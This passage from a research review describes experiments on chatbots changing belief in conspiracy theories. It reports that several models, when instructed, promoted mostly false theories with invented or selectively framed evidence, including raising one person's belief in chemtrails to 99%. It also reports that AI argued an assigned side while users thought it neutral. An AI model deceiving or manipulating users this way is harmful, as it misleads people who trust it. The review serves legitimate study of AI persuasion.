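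In the version with short answers, the AI wrote about half as many words as in the baseline and made about a third fewer factual claims, with no detectable loss of effect. It mostly cut social and rhetorical material. Belief also tended to drop more when the AI's first message contained more evidence and more references to sources, but not when it contained more rapport or storytelling. These links are correlational, and another language model rated the messages.

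The second experiment tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. Costello and colleagues estimate that one message retained 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so most of the benefit did not depend on a back-and-forth exchange.

That single message is a written explanation like those in earlier sections, but the AI wrote it after learning what the reader believed and why. It produced a large change, whereas Hsu and colleagues found that GPT-4's one-sentence explanations did no better than a warning tag. Tailoring may explain some of this contrast, but the studies also differed in text length, type of claim and comparison group. *Just the Facts* did not test equally detailed evidence written for a general audience, so it cannot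 show how much the tailoring contributed.

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing a bare verdict with an explained one. Their 1,802 participants were Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Chatbot conversations about a participant's specific claim reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Also tailoring the arguments to participants' values made no significant difference.

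Evidence about an event is not always available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested conversations soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a political activist, in September 2025. In the first days after the Trump shooting, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, but the conversations still reduced belief in conspiracies. The AI may have relied more on reasoning, such as pointing out that an unexplained detail is not evidence of a plot. Such a conversation would not match the version without evidence in *Just the Facts*, which also excluded reasoned argument.

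### Whether people need to know that it is an AI

An AI might persuade people because they consider it impartial or well informed, regardless of its arguments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. GPT-4o wrote the messages in both cases. The study covered conspiracy theories and other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones.

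Belief fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for the other beliefs, and how the speaker was labeled made no significant difference. People in the "expert" group were not told that the speaker was human, but 45% later described the speaker as human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

If trust in AI were the main cause, the effect should have been smaller when people thought they were talking to an expert. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the evidence caused the effect and that a human who could assemble the same facts would do as well. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the source may still matter in some cases.

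The supposed source of the messages did matter in an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the messages, but some participants believed that a journalist, a communication student or a social worker in training had written them. Compared with a control conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human label.

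The human label's advantage may be smaller than the 5.9 points measured, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. These people were roughly a third of those who got the human label, and they may have been the more sceptical participants. The AI-label group lost nobody for this reason. If the conversation had not changed the beliefs of those 87 at all, the advantage would shrink to about 1.4 points.

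Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, but participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and lower perceived neutrality went with smaller changes in belief. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health topics, or have become warier of it in general since Boissin and colleagues collected their data. The AI label did not help in either study, but the results differ on whether it does harm.

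Attitudes to AI still somewhat affect how much a chatbot persuades people. *Just the Facts* also pools three experiments with 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a further drop in belief of about two points, but people well below average in trust still lowered their belief ratings by 10.7 points more than the control group. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive, and their trust in chatbots fell slightly.

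### Reasons about the claim instead of the model

Unlike word-importance explanations, the messages in these conversations address the claim and the person's reasons for believing it, and they need not reveal anything about the model. In the original experiments, the researchers told the AI in advance to argue against the theory, while participants thought they were talking to a neutral system. The AI took that side because of the instruction rather than the evidence it cited, so its messages were unfaithful as explanations of its behaviour, even when every fact in them was true.

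The chatbot's messages respond to what the listener already believes, as both Miller and Spillner et al. recommend. Participants typed in their beliefs, so the chatbot didn't have to guess them as a fact-checker does. But people who rely on such messages depend on whoever chose which side the AI argues for.

### Conversations that raise false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues reversed the instruction for half of their 3,996 participants. Everyone named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. A check of the theories in the first three experiments classified about nine in ten as false. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale:

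| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Both versions of GPT-4o that had no instruction to be accurate were about as effective at strengthening conspiracy beliefs as at weakening them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the standard GPT-4o supported the idea with invented evidence. People could not reliably tell invented facts from real ones, as with the one-shot deceptive explanations that Danry and colleagues tested.

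The one difference in favour of the truth was that the unrestricted GPT-4o moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes.

In the same experiment, people rated the arguments of the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those of the AI that argued against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and found more new information in them. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for the theory and by 0.37 after arguments against it. People may have responded better to the AI that argued for the theory partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat credible and liked having an AI agree with them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports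 a related result from Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was wrong.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained almost as effective at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did support the theory, it still raised belief somewhat, mostly by selecting true facts and leaving out the context.

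When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to support a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but the three other companies' models in the same experiment usually complied.

Changes in what people were willing to post did not match the changes in belief. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for a theory, that proportion rose by less than nine points with either model, and neither increase was statistically significant. People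 may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately consider likely, although nobody in the study published anything.

The false beliefs were also reversible. After the unrestricted GPT-4o promoted a theory, participants learned in a second conversation that the AI had misled them, and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came within minutes, from researchers who had a record of every false claim. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such correction, and may have little reason to look for one if the conversation has increased their trust in AI.
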